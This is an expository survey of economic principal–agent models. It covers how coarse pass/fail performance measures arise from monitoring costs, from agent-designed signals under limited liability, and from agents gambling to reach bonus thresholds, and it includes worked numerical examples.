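Adding a third category saves 2c² in wages, and adding a fourth saves only another 0.5c². If each extra category costs the same amount, pass or fail is best when that amount is more than 2c², and three categories are best when it is between 0.5c² and 2c². Most of the benefit of detail comes from the first few categories, but the best number depends on what each one costs and is not always two.

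Cheaper sorting weakens the case for pass-or-fail monitoring. Li and Yang prove that when the sorting cost depends only on the number of categories, lowering the processing cost never reduces the optimal number of categories. They point to surveys by Bloom and Van Reenen in which manufacturers with better access to information technology used finer performance grades.

When sorting performance into categories is costly, an overseer may also judge agents together. Rating two agents separately as pass or fail requires four categories, one for each combination of results, while a single verdict on the pair requires only two. The joint verdict can take the form of a team bonus or a tournament between the agents. Li and Yang find that it is cheaper when processing is costly enough, even if neither agent's work affects the other's results.

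The cost of writing a contract can also make it coarse. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) derive this result from the cost of specifying which evidence will count.

### When data are plentiful

If data become cheap, Li and Yang's overseer may want more categories, but the gain from using them may also become very small. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies an overseer who sees n free, independent signals of a single action, such as repeated scans of a part that a factory worker has assembled. The agent is risk-averse and chooses from a finite set of actions. As n grows, the cost of the best contract approaches the first-best cost. Frick, Iijima and Ishii ask how quickly the cost of a contract with only two wages does the same.

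It gets there at the same exponential rate as the best contract. In both cases the extra cost is

exp[−Kn + o(n)],

where o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n. The number K measures how easily the overseer can detect the cheaper action that is hardest to tell from the intended one. Formally, it is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(probability under the cheaper action / probability under the intended action), taken over signals that the cheaper action produces.

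Suppose each scan comes out clean with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.6 if it shirks. Then K = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105, so each extra scan cuts the remaining cost by roughly 10%, apart from the slower-moving terms. When there are many scans, the overseer gains more from collecting 1% more of them than from replacing the two-wage contract with the best possible one.

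The two-wage contract achieves this rate only with a lenient cutoff. In the scan example, with many scans, the cutoff should be close to 60% clean scans, the average for a shirking agent, rather than the 70% midpoint. Failing an agent who worked is a more expensive mistake than passing one who shirked, because a risk-averse agent has to be compensated for the risk of failing even if it never shirks. If the test passes some shirkers, the overseer can maintain the incentive to work by widening the gap between the two wages. The overseer should therefore make the test as lenient as it can while still getting the agent to work.

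The best pass-or-fail test is not always lenient. In the logarithmic example, it failed a working agent 84% of the time. The minimum wage was the binding constraint there, so the overseer paid every bonus on top of a wage it had to pay anyway. In the main model of Frick and colleagues, wages can fall low enough for the overseer to hold the agent to its outside option. When a higher minimum wage prevents this, two wages still achieve the best possible rate, but that rate is slower.

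Finer pay rules can do much worse than two-wage contracts. Frick and colleagues show that pay that rises linearly with measured performance approaches the first-best more slowly than any exponential rate, because it exposes a working agent to risk across the whole range of results. But linear pay is only one fine rule, and the best contract overall costs no more than the best two-wage contract for any given n, and usually costs less. Convergence rates also do not show how much data is enough, although in an example with normal signals and constant absolute risk aversion, lenient two-wage contracts come close to the first-best with moderate amounts of data.

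The finite set of actions matters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a company that pays people to label preference data for language models and inspects n of their labels. When annotators can vary their effort continuously, the extra cost of two-wage contracts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), which is slower than the best achievable rate. Inspecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 then reduces the extra cost by a factor of about 14. An annotator who can choose any level of effort can always shirk by an amount too small to detect reliably, so no fixed K separates the intended effort from the alternatives. Given enough data, a pass mark works very well when the choice is between doing the job and skipping it, but it is much less effective against slight carelessness.

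### When two signal values are too few

An overseer may also need more than two results because it has more than one decision to make. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Screening*, consider a seller who can investigate a buyer before deciding whether to sell and what to charge. Only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to them, so the problem is hidden information rather than hidden effort. The seller never needs more than three signal values for each report a buyer might make.

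The bound depends on the number of decisions that can switch. A graph of the seller's payoff against the evidence, before subtracting the cost of information, has straight pieces with a corner wherever a decision switches. Subtracting the cost, which is strictly convex, makes each piece curve downwards. A straight line resting on top of the graph can touch each curved piece at most once, so the best signal has at most one value per piece. One switching decision gives two pieces and therefore at most two values, and two decisions give at most three.

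Without limited liability, the rule for selling determines the price, and two signal values are enough. Limited liability keeps payments between zero and a maximum, so the seller must set the price separately in response to the evidence. This second decision raises the bound on the number of signal values to three. A lender might similarly approve an application, decline it or refer it for further review. Adding a choice of quality raises the bound to four.

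These numbers are upper limits. When Sun and Zhang solved a version with 80 buyer types numerically and optimised it fully, no report required more than two values. They also present the result of Georgiadis and Szentes as the case with one decision, in which the overseer either imposes a fixed punishment or does not. This simplifies the original considerably, because Georgiadis and Szentes let the overseer choose any wage above a minimum for each score, and they need a condition on risk aversion to get two scores. Their model also includes limited liability, so limited liability doesn't always require a third value. The count is still a useful guide. For example, an employer who uses one review both to set a bonus and to decide on dismissal may have good reason to want three possible results.

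### When coarseness serves the overseer

So far, extra information has been at worst a waste of money, because the overseer could commit to ignoring it. Zhu (2019) shows that extra information can be destructive when the overseer cannot make that commitment. The paper studies a continuing relationship with private monitoring, where the agent does not see the overseer's information. If the monitoring system works well and the overseer adds information with little statistical power but strong incentive power, the best contract can collapse into one under which the agent never works.

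The earlier grades example gives a rough intuition, though it is not Zhu's model. An overseer that can pay at most 0.5 gets the agent to work by paying that amount for any A. Suppose it can also recognise an outstanding A, which a working agent earns 3% of the time and a shirking agent never earns. An outstanding A is the strongest evidence of work, but paying 0.5 for it alone raises the agent's expected pay from working by only 0.015, and the agent needs 0.1. An overseer bound by the old rule would keep paying for every A, but if the agent expects the overseer to reward only outstanding A's, it shirks. A pass-or-fail report would then help the overseer by hiding which A's are outstanding, so that it could not later reward only those.

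A coarse signal is therefore better for the overseer if finer evidence costs more than it saves in pay, if data are so plentiful that finer pay adds almost nothing, or if the overseer could not be trusted to use the detail well. The cutoff still has to be in the right place. In Li and Yang's example, a working agent passes one time in three under the best cutoff, and the average wage is 27c². A cutoff so low that a working agent passes 80% of the time also gets the agent to work, but it raises the average wage to 125c². The agent's expected utility after the cost of effort rises from 2c to 9c, so the agent would much prefer the lower cutoff.

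## When the agent chooses the signal, two values are enough

An agent who gains from a badly placed cutoff has a good reason to help place it. Mahzoon and colleagues let the agent design the whole signal before the overseer sets pay. They show that the agent never needs more than two signal values, and that under some conditions two values let it keep the entire gain from its effort. The agent chooses a coarse signal to earn more, unlike the overseer in the monitoring models, who chose one to save money.

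### The order of moves

The agent first commits to an information structure π(s|x), where s is the signal value and x is output. The overseer then offers nonnegative payments w(s). The agent chooses effort last, and effort affects the signal only through output. Both parties care only about expected money.

The overseer receives the true output whatever the signal shows. Noise in the signal affects only the agent's pay and, through that, the effort the overseer is willing to pay for. Mahzoon and colleagues offer two interpretations of this setup. In one, the overseer can't observe output when it pays. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, give the example of a long project whose quality may not become clear until it is finished. In the other, the overseer can see output, but the contract makes pay depend on some other measure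 that the two parties negotiated. Xia also separates the outcome the overseer cares about from the measure it can pay on, to compare measures without changing the job.

Take again the agent whose high effort costs 0.3 and always succeeds, and whose low effort costs nothing and succeeds one time in five. Suppose it designs a signal that shows every success as "high" and also shows a failure as "high" with probability q. An idle agent then gets a "high" with probability 0.2 + 0.8q, so the bonus w must satisfy w − 0.3 ≥ (0.2 + 0.8q)w, or

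w ≥ 0.3/[0.8(1 − q)].

| Failures shown as "high" (q) | Chance of "high" when idle | Bonus the overseer pays | Overseer's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.531 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | none | 0.20 | 0 |

As q rises, the overseer has to pay a larger bonus for the same work. It can get 0.2 from an idle agent without paying anything, so it stops paying once the necessary bonus exceeds 0.8. The agent's best choice is therefore q = 0.531, the highest value at which the overseer will still pay. An inspector who checked 47% of jobs at random and counted the rest as good would produce the same signal.

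In each of the first four rows of the table, high effort costs the agent 0.3 and yields a surplus of 0.7, so the noise only moves money from the overseer to the agent. The agent also cannot use noise to get paid for work that the overseer would otherwise decline to buy. The overseer pays for high effort up to a cost of 0.64, both when output is visible and when the agent designs the signal.

### The game as a choice of points

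With more than two effort levels, a bonus that deters one kind of shirking may do little against another. Mahzoon and colleagues keep track of this with a geometric version of the game. Suppose the agent wants the overseer to induce effort e*. For a signal value s and an alternative effort eᵢ, let

dᵢ(s) = 1 − p(s|eᵢ)/p(s|e*),

where p(s|e) is the probability of s under effort e. This is the incentive against eᵢ that the overseer gets from each unit of average pay it spends on s, the same quantity as in the last column of the grades table. Each signal value becomes a point with one coordinate for every alternative effort.

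If the overseer divides its pay among several signal values, it gets a weighted average of their points, where the weights are the shares of average pay. It can therefore reach any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. At a point with coordinates dᵢ, the average pay needed for e* is

the largest value of [c(e*) − c(eᵢ)]/dᵢ among the cheaper efforts eᵢ,

provided that each of these dᵢ is positive. The overseer would like large coordinates, since pay at the origin provides no incentive at all. If some efforts cost more than e*, the bonus must also be low enough not to tempt the agent into those, which rules out some points.

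The agent moves first and chooses the set from which the overseer will pick. Two things limit its choice. Every signal value is a mixture of outputs, so its point must lie in the convex hull of the output points. And the average of the signal's points, weighted by their probabilities under e*, is always the origin, because the probabilities under any effort add up to one. Mahzoon and colleagues prove that these are the only limits, so the agent can produce any convex set with finitely many corners that lies within that hull and contains the origin.

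The two-outcome example has only one alternative effort, so all the points lie on a line. A visible success is at 0.8, so high effort costs the overseer 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With the agent's signal, the furthest point the overseer can reach is only 0.375, so the cost rises to 0.3/0.375 = 0.8.

How often a signal value occurs doesn't matter here, because the overseer can offset a rare "high" with a larger bonus. If the agent halved the chance of a "high" after both successes and failures, the bonus would double to 1.6 and average pay would still be 0.8. Mahzoon and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how a sender designs information to influence someone else's decision. In that theory, frequencies also matter.

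### Why a third value adds nothing

Suppose the agent has designed a signal with many values, and the overseer induces e* by paying w(s) after each value s. The agent can replace this signal with a two-valued one that, after each old value s, is "high" with a probability proportional to w(s) and "low" otherwise. In the grades example, the overseer with a pay ceiling of 0.4 paid 0.4 for an A, 0.2 for a B and nothing for a C. The new signal would be "high" after every A and half of the B's, and the overseer would pay 0.4 for a "high".

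The agent's expected pay under this bonus is the same as under the old rule for every effort it could choose, so the overseer can still induce e* at the same cost. Because the two-valued signal is a garbling of the old one, the overseer could already have imitated any payment rule based on it, with the same expected pay for every effort. No effort, including e*, has therefore become cheaper to induce. If e* was the overseer's best choice under the detailed signal, it still is, and the agent earns the same as before.

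In the geometric version, the points of the two-valued signal are the ends of a line segment through the origin, and one end is the point the overseer chose from the original set. The segment lies inside that set, so the overseer keeps its chosen point but loses the alternatives off the line. Some of those alternatives may have been good ways to induce a different effort, which is why the agent can often do better with a coarse signal than by revealing output.

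The proof depends on the agent's risk neutrality, because it replaces moderate payments with a chance of a large one. A risk-neutral agent responds only to the expected payment for each effort, and a single lottery can reproduce any list of expected payments. Two values are therefore enough even though the overseer has many payments to set, whereas Sun and Zhang's seller could need a third value because of a second decision.

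### Three outcomes and a better effort

The main example in Mahzoon and colleagues has three effort levels and an output of 0, 1 or 2, which is also the output's value to the overseer.

| Effort | Cost | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 | Chance of output 2 | Average output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
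| High | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

High effort is first-best by a small margin. If the agent reveals output, the overseer can get middle effort by paying 1/3 when output is 2 and nothing otherwise. Average pay is then 0.15, the overseer keeps 1.25, and the agent's net gain is 0.05. The cheapest way to get high effort is to pay about 0.62 when output is 2 and 0.29 when output is 0. The overseer pays for zero output because it is twice as likely under high effort as under middle effort, which makes it evidence against middle effort. Average pay rises to 0.493, and the overseer keeps 1.157. The overseer chooses middle effort because high effort would add 0.25 to average output but 0.343 to average pay.

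When the agent chooses the signal, the solution of Mahzoon and colleagues has "high" appear with probability 27/83 after an output of 0, 15/83 after an output of 1 and 41/83 after an output of 2. The chance of a "high" is 0.278 for an idle agent, 0.329 for middle effort and 0.430 for high effort. The overseer pays a bonus of about 1.98 for a "high", and the agent chooses high effort, so the bonus averages 0.85. The overseer keeps 0.80 and the agent earns 0.55.

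The agent has chosen a signal whose chance of reading "high" rises in exact proportion to the cost of effort, by about 0.051 for each 0.1 of cost. A bonus below 1.98 doesn't repay any level of effort, so the agent stays idle. A bonus of 1.98 exactly repays every level, and the agent expects 0.55 after costs whichever it chooses. The model assumes, as most of this literature does, that an indifferent agent does what the overseer prefers. The overseer could use the same bonus to get middle effort, but it would then keep only 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75. It can no longer get middle effort cheaply by paying a small bonus for the best output.

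This signal is less likely to be "high" when output is 1 than when output is 0, which would look perverse in an employment contract. It works because an output of 1 is the clearest sign that the agent did not choose high effort. That output occurs half the time under either of the other two efforts, but only 15% of the time under high effort.

Requiring that "high" never become less likely as output rises would not help the overseer in this example. With such a signal, moving from middle to high effort raises the chance of a "high" by no more than moving from idle to middle does, although it costs the agent twice as much. The overseer can then get middle effort for at most half the bonus that high effort requires, and always prefers to. But the agent can still make middle effort expensive. If an output of 2 always shows as "high" and lower outputs do so 57% of the time, the overseer has to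 pay a bonus of about 0.78 for middle effort and keeps 0.80, the same as before.

| Signal | Effort | Average pay | Overseer | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output revealed | Middle | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Agent's best two-valued signal | High | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Agent's best two-valued signal that never falls with output | Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The restriction costs the agent 0.05 and wastes the gain from high effort, and the overseer gets nothing for it.

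### When the agent can take the whole surplus

Mahzoon and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a general condition for this outcome. Let e* be the first-best effort, e₁ the free one, and G the extra output, in value to the overseer, that e* brings on average compared with e₁. Consider the point with coordinates

dᵢ* = [c(e*) − c(eᵢ)]/G.

If this point lies in the convex hull of the output points, the agent can design a two-valued signal under which the overseer induces e* and keeps only what an idle agent would have produced. The agent gets the rest, G − c(e*). In the three-outcome example, G is 0.85 and the point is (0.3/0.85, 0.2/0.85), or about (0.353, 0.235).

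The condition also has a meaning in terms of pay. It holds if there is some schedule of non-negative payments for output that gives the agent an expected payment of

c(eᵢ) + G − c(e*)

for every effort eᵢ. This schedule repays the cost of each effort and adds the same fixed profit to all of them. In the example, payments of about 0.64, 0.36 and 0.98 for outputs of 0, 1 and 2 do this, with a profit of 0.55. The agent then turns the schedule into a lottery, as in the proof above, so that the overseer can offer this pattern of payments or scale it up and down but can't change its shape.

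Under such a signal, the overseer can induce any effort it wants by paying the agent's effort cost plus a fixed fee. Its payoff is total surplus minus a constant, so it chooses the effort with the largest surplus. The roles are reversed when the overseer rents out the task for a fixed fee, because the agent then pays the fee and chooses the effort. In both cases, whoever chooses the effort receives the full gain from any increase in surplus.

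The condition fails when output is too weak a sign of effort. Suppose high effort in the two-outcome example cost 0.7. It would still be worth doing, since its surplus of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 from an idle agent. But even if the overseer observed output directly, it would need to offer a bonus of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and would keep only 0.125. It does better by paying nothing and keeping the 0.2. The agent can't fix this, because a designed signal can't remove noise from output.

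For the same reason, better data give the agent more scope in choosing the signal. Mahzoon and colleagues consider output that usually matches the agent's effort but shows each other effort level with a small probability ε. If ε is small enough, the agent can always get first-best effort and keep the whole surplus. Yet if output were a perfect record of effort and the agent revealed it, the overseer could pay exactly the cost of effort and leave the agent no surplus. The agent therefore gains the most from controlling the measure when its work is easy to measure.

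### Efficient, and bad for the overseer

In the three-outcome example, the agent's signal maximizes total surplus, raising it by 0.05 compared with revealing output. The agent gains 0.50, but 0.45 of that comes from the overseer. The two could share the improvement if the agent revealed output, worked hard and accepted a smaller payment, but the agent can't commit to working hard. Both would also be better off if the agent bought the right to choose the signal for an up-front payment between 0.45 and 0.50, but limited liability rules out payments from the agent.

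Mahzoon and colleagues apply the model to Bebchuk and Fried's complaint in a 2004 book that boards favour chief executives over shareholders. They accept that executives may influence the measures that determine their pay, but add that this can make the firm more efficient, because an executive who expects to keep the surplus will choose measures that maximise it. Even if they are right about efficiency, shareholders would not benefit, because in the model the firm's owners get exactly what they would have got from an executive who made no effort.

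Two-valued signals are optimal in both models, but only Georgiadis and Szentes's overseer has a reason to choose a pass-or-fail measure. That overseer would refuse a more detailed signal if it had to pay for the extra monitoring. The overseer in this model would accept one, because moving from the agent's signal to revealed output raises its payoff from 0.80 to 1.25.

### Which divisions any signal could produce

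Babichenko and colleagues look for every pair of payoffs that some signal could produce, whoever designs it, once the overseer responds with its best payment rule. In their model, the signal depends directly on the agent's action. The agent can refuse to act, in which case both parties get zero.

Let r be the overseer's average income from an action and c its cost to the agent, with r₁ and c₁ the values for the cheapest action other than refusing. The overseer can ignore the signal and pay a flat c₁, which gets it r₁ − c₁. So under any signal, the overseer gets at least that amount, and never less than zero. The agent also gets at least zero. Babichenko and colleagues prove that, for a risk-neutral agent, any division of any action's surplus, r − c, is possible as long as both parties get at least these minimums.

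Two values are again enough. To get an action with cost c at an average payment of t, the signal is always "high" for that action and for any costlier one. For cheaper actions it is "high" with probability

1 − (c − c₁)/t,

and the overseer pays t for a "high". An agent that wants to deviate now has no reason to choose anything but the cheapest action, since every other cheap action has the same chance of the bonus and costs at least as much. In the two-outcome example, c is 0.3 and c₁ is 0. A payment of 0.3 requires an idle agent never to get a "high", and the overseer keeps all 0.7. A payment of 0.8 requires an idle agent to get a "high" 62.5% of the time, exactly as under the agent's own signal. Any division between these two is also possible.

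Whenever the agent can take the whole surplus, the agent's best signal is therefore also the worst possible signal for the overseer. Even a designer trying to harm the overseer could not choose a worse one, as long as the overseer knows how the signal works.

*Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party* (Lin and Zhang, 2023) gives the choice of signal to a neutral planner, something like a board of directors that mediates between shareholders and managers. The planner picks the division of the surplus it likes best from those that Babichenko and colleagues found possible, then builds a two-valued signal to produce it. If it wants to help whichever party is worse off, it would give each side 0.35 in the two-outcome example, by showing 42% of failures as "high". In the three-outcome example, the same planner would choose the agent's favourite division, 0.80 for the overseer and 0.55 for the agent.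 The overseer's minimum of 0.80 is already more than half of the surplus, so the most equal division possible gives it exactly that minimum.

Lin and Zhang's planner can base the signal on effort itself, while the agent in the model of Mahzoon and colleagues can only garble output. The latter model is therefore not quite what Lin and Zhang call it, the special case of theirs in which the planner cares only about the agent. If high effort costs 0.7 in the two-outcome example, a signal of effort can still produce high effort, with the overseer keeping between 0.2 and 0.3, but a signal based on output can't. The two models agree when output is informative enough to satisfy the condition in Theorem 1.

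Babichenko and colleagues also show that two values suffice when the agent is risk-averse, a case the lottery argument could not cover. A signal can now waste surplus by exposing a hard-working agent to risk, so many more pairs of payoffs become possible. The agent would instead choose a signal under which the intended action always produces a "high", so that it earns its bonus with certainty.

### What the agent's power depends on

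The agent gets a share only because of limited liability. If the overseer could impose fines, it could pay 0.3 for a "high" in the two-outcome example and charge 0.5 for a "low". An idle agent would then expect 0.625 × 0.3 − 0.375 × 0.5 = 0, and a hard-working one would also expect zero after the cost of effort. The overseer would keep all 0.7 despite the noise. Without the noise, a fine of 0.075 would be enough. Babichenko and colleagues show that, in general, signals can produce the same actions without limited liability as with it, but the agent's payoff is always zero. A noisy measure is much more harmful to an overseer who can only withhold rewards than to one who can also impose large penalties.

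The agent must also be able to bind itself to the signal. Once the overseer has promised 0.8 for a "high", the agent would like every failure to show as "high", and it would then have no reason to work. An overseer that expected this would promise nothing, so the agent needs the commitment as much as the overseer does. Mahzoon and colleagues rely on the courts to justify assuming that the agent can commit, and they also argue that a measure has to be well defined before pay can depend on it. This argument is reasonable for goals scored or a share price, but it is harder to defend for a random rule such as "report 53% of failures as successes", unless someone other than the agent runs the lottery, as in a random inspection scheme.

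The minimum that Babichenko and colleagues establish holds only if the overseer knows the information structure. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that the agent's signal reports output accurately, and offers a bonus of 0.375, which would be enough if that were true. The agent would earn 0.075 after costs by working hard and 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, by staying idle, so it stays idle. The overseer gets 0.2 − 0.234, a small loss, when it could have had 0.2 by paying nothing.

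Yet the agent earns less by deceiving the overseer in this way. It earns 0.234 when the overseer doesn't know about the noise and 0.50 when the overseer does, because the overseer then raises the bonus to compensate. Even an agent that secretly reported every failure as "high" would earn only 0.375. In this model, the agent does best with a poor measure that it openly declares. This no longer holds if the agent can wait for the 0.8 bonus and then corrupt the signal, but that is falsification and breaks the commitment.

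The agent's calculation also has to be precise. Under the agent's best signal, the overseer is indifferent between paying 0.8 and paying nothing, so an agent that slightly overestimates the value of its work gets no bonus. A cautious agent would leave the overseer some margin. If it shows only half of failures as "high", it gets 0.05 less than its optimum, and the overseer gets 0.05 more than it would by paying nothing.

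The assumption that matters most in practice is probably that the overseer can't reject the measure. The overseer may choose any payment rule, including no bonus, but it can't ask for a different signal or hire someone else. Suppose instead that the overseer could verify output itself for 0.1 after seeing what the agent proposed. It could get 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.525 that way, so the agent would have to offer a signal at least that good for the overseer. The agent would do best to show about 21% of failures as "high", which would leave the agent 0.175. Every reduction in the cost of verification would move the same amount from the agent to the overseer. The overseer would gain in the same way from an equally able competitor willing to work for a bonus on true output.

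Mahzoon and colleagues suggest that such bargaining power may explain a difference between contracts in American and European football. NFL contracts are extremely detailed and depend on many measures of individual and team performance, while English Premier League contracts often depend on a coarse measure, such as whether a player scores a certain number of goals. They think stronger competition for players in European football may give players more say over the measure. They call this a casual observation, and the two sports also differ in how easily a club can separate one player's contribution from the team's.

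A bonus for reaching a set number of goals doesn't show that the player chose it, because the overseer in the two-outcome example also pays a single bonus for a single result when output is revealed. An idle agent would earn the bonus 20% of the time if the overseer could use true output, and 62.5% of the time if the agent designed the signal. To tell whom a pass mark favours, one would need to know how often someone who made no effort would pass.

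## When the agent can gamble to reach a threshold

Suppose an overseer pays a bonus of 1 for output of at least 1 and nothing for less. Shortly before the deadline, the agent has produced 0.5, which would earn nothing if handed in. It could instead stake all of it on a fair gamble that ends in 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average output would still be 0.5, but it would have a 50% chance of the bonus. In the same way, an agent with 0.8 can get an 80% chance, and one with 0.2 a 20% chance. A risk-neutral agent below the cutoff therefore expects a payment equal to what it has already produced, just as if the overseer paid 1 per unit up to a maximum of 1.

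The agent's odds of passing improve if it can lose more than it has produced. If output can fall to −1, an agent holding 0.5 can gamble between −1 and 1 and pass 75% of the time. If output can fall to −9, the same agent passes 95% of the time, and an agent that has produced nothing passes 90% of the time. Limited liability makes this gamble attractive to the agent because the overseer bears the rare large loss.

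### Every rule becomes its concave cover

In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) work out how the overseer should respond to this gambling. In their model, the overseer first sets a payment s(y) for each final output y, and no payment can fall below a fixed minimum. The agent then chooses its effort, which produces an interim output x that only the agent sees. Higher interim output is always stronger evidence of effort. The agent can then replace x with any gamble that has the same average, at no cost, so it can add risk but not remove it. Output has a lowest possible value. The overseer can't use interim reports to catch the gamble, for instance because the agent could gamble at any moment.

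An agent holding x picks the best available gamble between a lower output w and a higher output z, so it expects

sᶜ(x) = the largest value of (1 − p)s(w) + p·s(z), where (1 − p)w + pz = x.

sᶜ is the concave closure of s, the lowest concave curve that never falls below s. For the bonus in the opening example, with output never below zero, sᶜ(x) equals x up to the cutoff and 1 above it.

The overseer does at least as well by offering sᶜ directly. After each interim output, the agent expects the same payment as before, so it chooses the same effort, but it no longer has a reason to gamble. Average pay doesn't change, and an overseer who dislikes risk gains from the steadier output. Barron and colleagues can therefore take the usual problem and add a single "no-gaming" constraint, which requires the agent's utility to be concave in output.

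Linear pay is optimal for a risk-neutral agent under limited liability. Without gambling, the overseer would concentrate pay on the best results, but a concave rule can't do that, and the closest it can get is a straight line. Any strictly concave rule can be replaced by a line that starts at the same lowest payment and leaves the agent equally well off after effort costs. The agent then earns less for low output and more for high output, so it works at least as hard, and the overseer keeps the gain from any extra effort.

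For example, suppose output is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if the agent works and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 if it shirks. Work costs the agent 0.15. If the agent can't gamble, the cheapest rule that induces work pays 0.375 for an output of 2 and nothing otherwise. If it can gamble, an agent with an output of 1 takes an even chance of 0 or 2. A shirking agent has an output of 1 more often, so it benefits more from gambling. The gain in expected pay from working falls from 0.15 to about 0.11, which is less than the cost of work, so the agent shirks.

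| Payment rule | Average pay without gambling | Average pay with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 for an output of 2 | 0.188 | Agent shirks |
| 0.5 for an output of 2 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 per unit | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 for an output of 1 or 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the agent can gamble, no overseer can rely on the cheap bonus that worked before. The lowest cost of getting the agent to work rises from 0.188 to 0.325, and the agent's rent rises from about 0.04 to 0.175. Once the agent gambles, paying a bonus of 0.5 for an output of 2 costs the same as paying 0.25 per unit, because the two rules have the same concave closure. A risk-neutral overseer is therefore indifferent between them, and only a risk-averse overseer strictly prefers linear pay.

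Even linear pay becomes expensive if the agent can produce large losses. Suppose effort a produces a on average and costs a²/2, and the worst possible output is −L. To get effort a, the overseer has to pay a per unit of output above −L, which averages a(a + L). If L is close to zero, the overseer's best choice is an effort of about 1/2, which leaves it about 1/4 on average. If L is 0.5, the best effort is 1/4 and the overseer keeps 1/16. If L is 1 or more, paying for any effort loses money, even though the first-best effort is 1 whatever L is.

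### Costly gambles and risk-averse agents

Barron and colleagues also consider the case where gambling has a cost to the agent, such as the variance it adds. The best payment rule is then a straight line plus a term that grows at the same rate as the cost of the gamble. If the cost equals the variance, this term is the square of output. Pay rises faster as output increases, but never fast enough to make a gamble worthwhile, and the rule approaches a straight line as the cost of gambling falls.

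This extension justifies accelerating commissions but not a pass mark. With a bonus of 1 for output of at least 1, an agent with output of 0.99 can take a gamble with mean 0.99 that yields 1 with 90% probability and 0.90 otherwise. The variance of this gamble is only 0.0009. Any agent just short of a jump in pay therefore has a reason to gamble, even if it can only take very small gambles.

Risk aversion changes the shape of pay because the no-gaming constraint applies to utility, not money. If the payment floor binds, the best rule makes utility linear in output over the range that suggests too little effort, and utility can flatten out above that range. For an agent whose utility is the square root of its pay, this linearity means that pay rises with the square of the difference between output and its lowest possible level. If the floor doesn't bind, the overseer may be able to use Holmström's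 original rule wherever it already makes utility concave in output, and make utility linear elsewhere.

### Why a money manager can still get a bonus

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, reach the opposite conclusion from similar premises. An investor hires a manager who chooses both effort and the riskiness of a portfolio. Both parties are risk-neutral, the manager has limited liability, and the investor sees only the return. Pay can't fall as the return rises, because the manager could destroy some of the return. The best contract nevertheless pays a fixed bonus when the return exceeds a cutoff.

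One example in the paper has three portfolios, each with returns spread evenly over a range. The table shows how often each portfolio would clear each of three possible cutoffs.

| Portfolio | Range of returns | Average return | Clears 4.2 | Clears 5 | Clears 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4 to 6 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Medium risk | 3.2 to 7.2 | 5.2 | 75% | 55% | 17.5% |
| High risk | 0 to 10 | 5 | 58% | 50% | 35% |

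A cutoff of 5 leads the manager to choose the medium-risk portfolio, which has the highest average return. A cutoff of 4.2 makes the manager too cautious, and one of 6.5 makes the manager too reckless. Suppose an idle manager can only hold a safe asset that returns 3, and so never reaches the cutoff of 5. If effort costs c, a bonus of c/0.55 covers that cost exactly on average and leaves the manager no rent.

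If an idle manager can also take risks, the investor generally has to leave the manager a rent and accept some inefficient risk. Palomino and Prat show that a bonus is still among the best contracts, as long as the first-order approach is valid. They also find that when returns are symmetric and effort has a small effect, the investor should set a low cutoff if changing the portfolio's risk reduces expected return only slightly. A low cutoff makes both hard-working and idle managers more cautious, and idleness is easier to detect when returns vary less. As a result, managers who can change risk with little loss of expected return take too little of it.

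The main difference between the two models is the range of gambles. Palomino and Prat's manager chooses one level of risk from a fixed family of portfolios, while Barron and colleagues' agent can design a gamble that lands exactly on the cutoff. Palomino and Prat's manager also chooses risk before seeing any results, and too much risk lowers the average return, but neither feature is enough to explain the disagreement. Barron and colleagues find that linear pay can still be optimal when the agent gambles before it knows its output, at least when the gamble amounts to randomising over effort. When they make gambling costly, they find that pay should rise faster as output increases, rather than jump by a bonus.

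Suppose the manager in the example could also take any fair gamble after seeing its return, with zero as the worst result. An idle manager holding 3 would then clear the cutoff of 5 with probability 0.6. A hard-working manager would switch to the low-risk portfolio, gamble only if the return was below 5, and clear the cutoff 95% of the time. The bonus would have to rise from about 1.8c to 2.9c, and average pay would rise from c to 2.7c.

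Real fund managers are somewhere between the two models. Palomino and Prat point out that managers can trade every day, while their bonuses depend on year-end results. They cite studies from the 1990s in which funds that were behind partway through the year took more risk and funds that were ahead took less. They suspect that bonuses are less likely to be optimal under these conditions.

### Shifted sales and lost revenue

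Moving sales between periods can have the same effect on pay as gambling. Suppose a salesperson has 2 units to sell over the year and gets a bonus of 1 for every quarter with sales of at least 1. Selling half a unit each quarter earns nothing, while selling one unit in each of two quarters earns 2. The salesperson then gets the bonus in half of the quarters, just as an agent holding 0.5 gets it half of the time by gambling. Barron and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent if the overseer must use the same rule in every period, so linear pay is optimal again. An overseer who could pay on the year's total would remove the incentive to move sales within the year.

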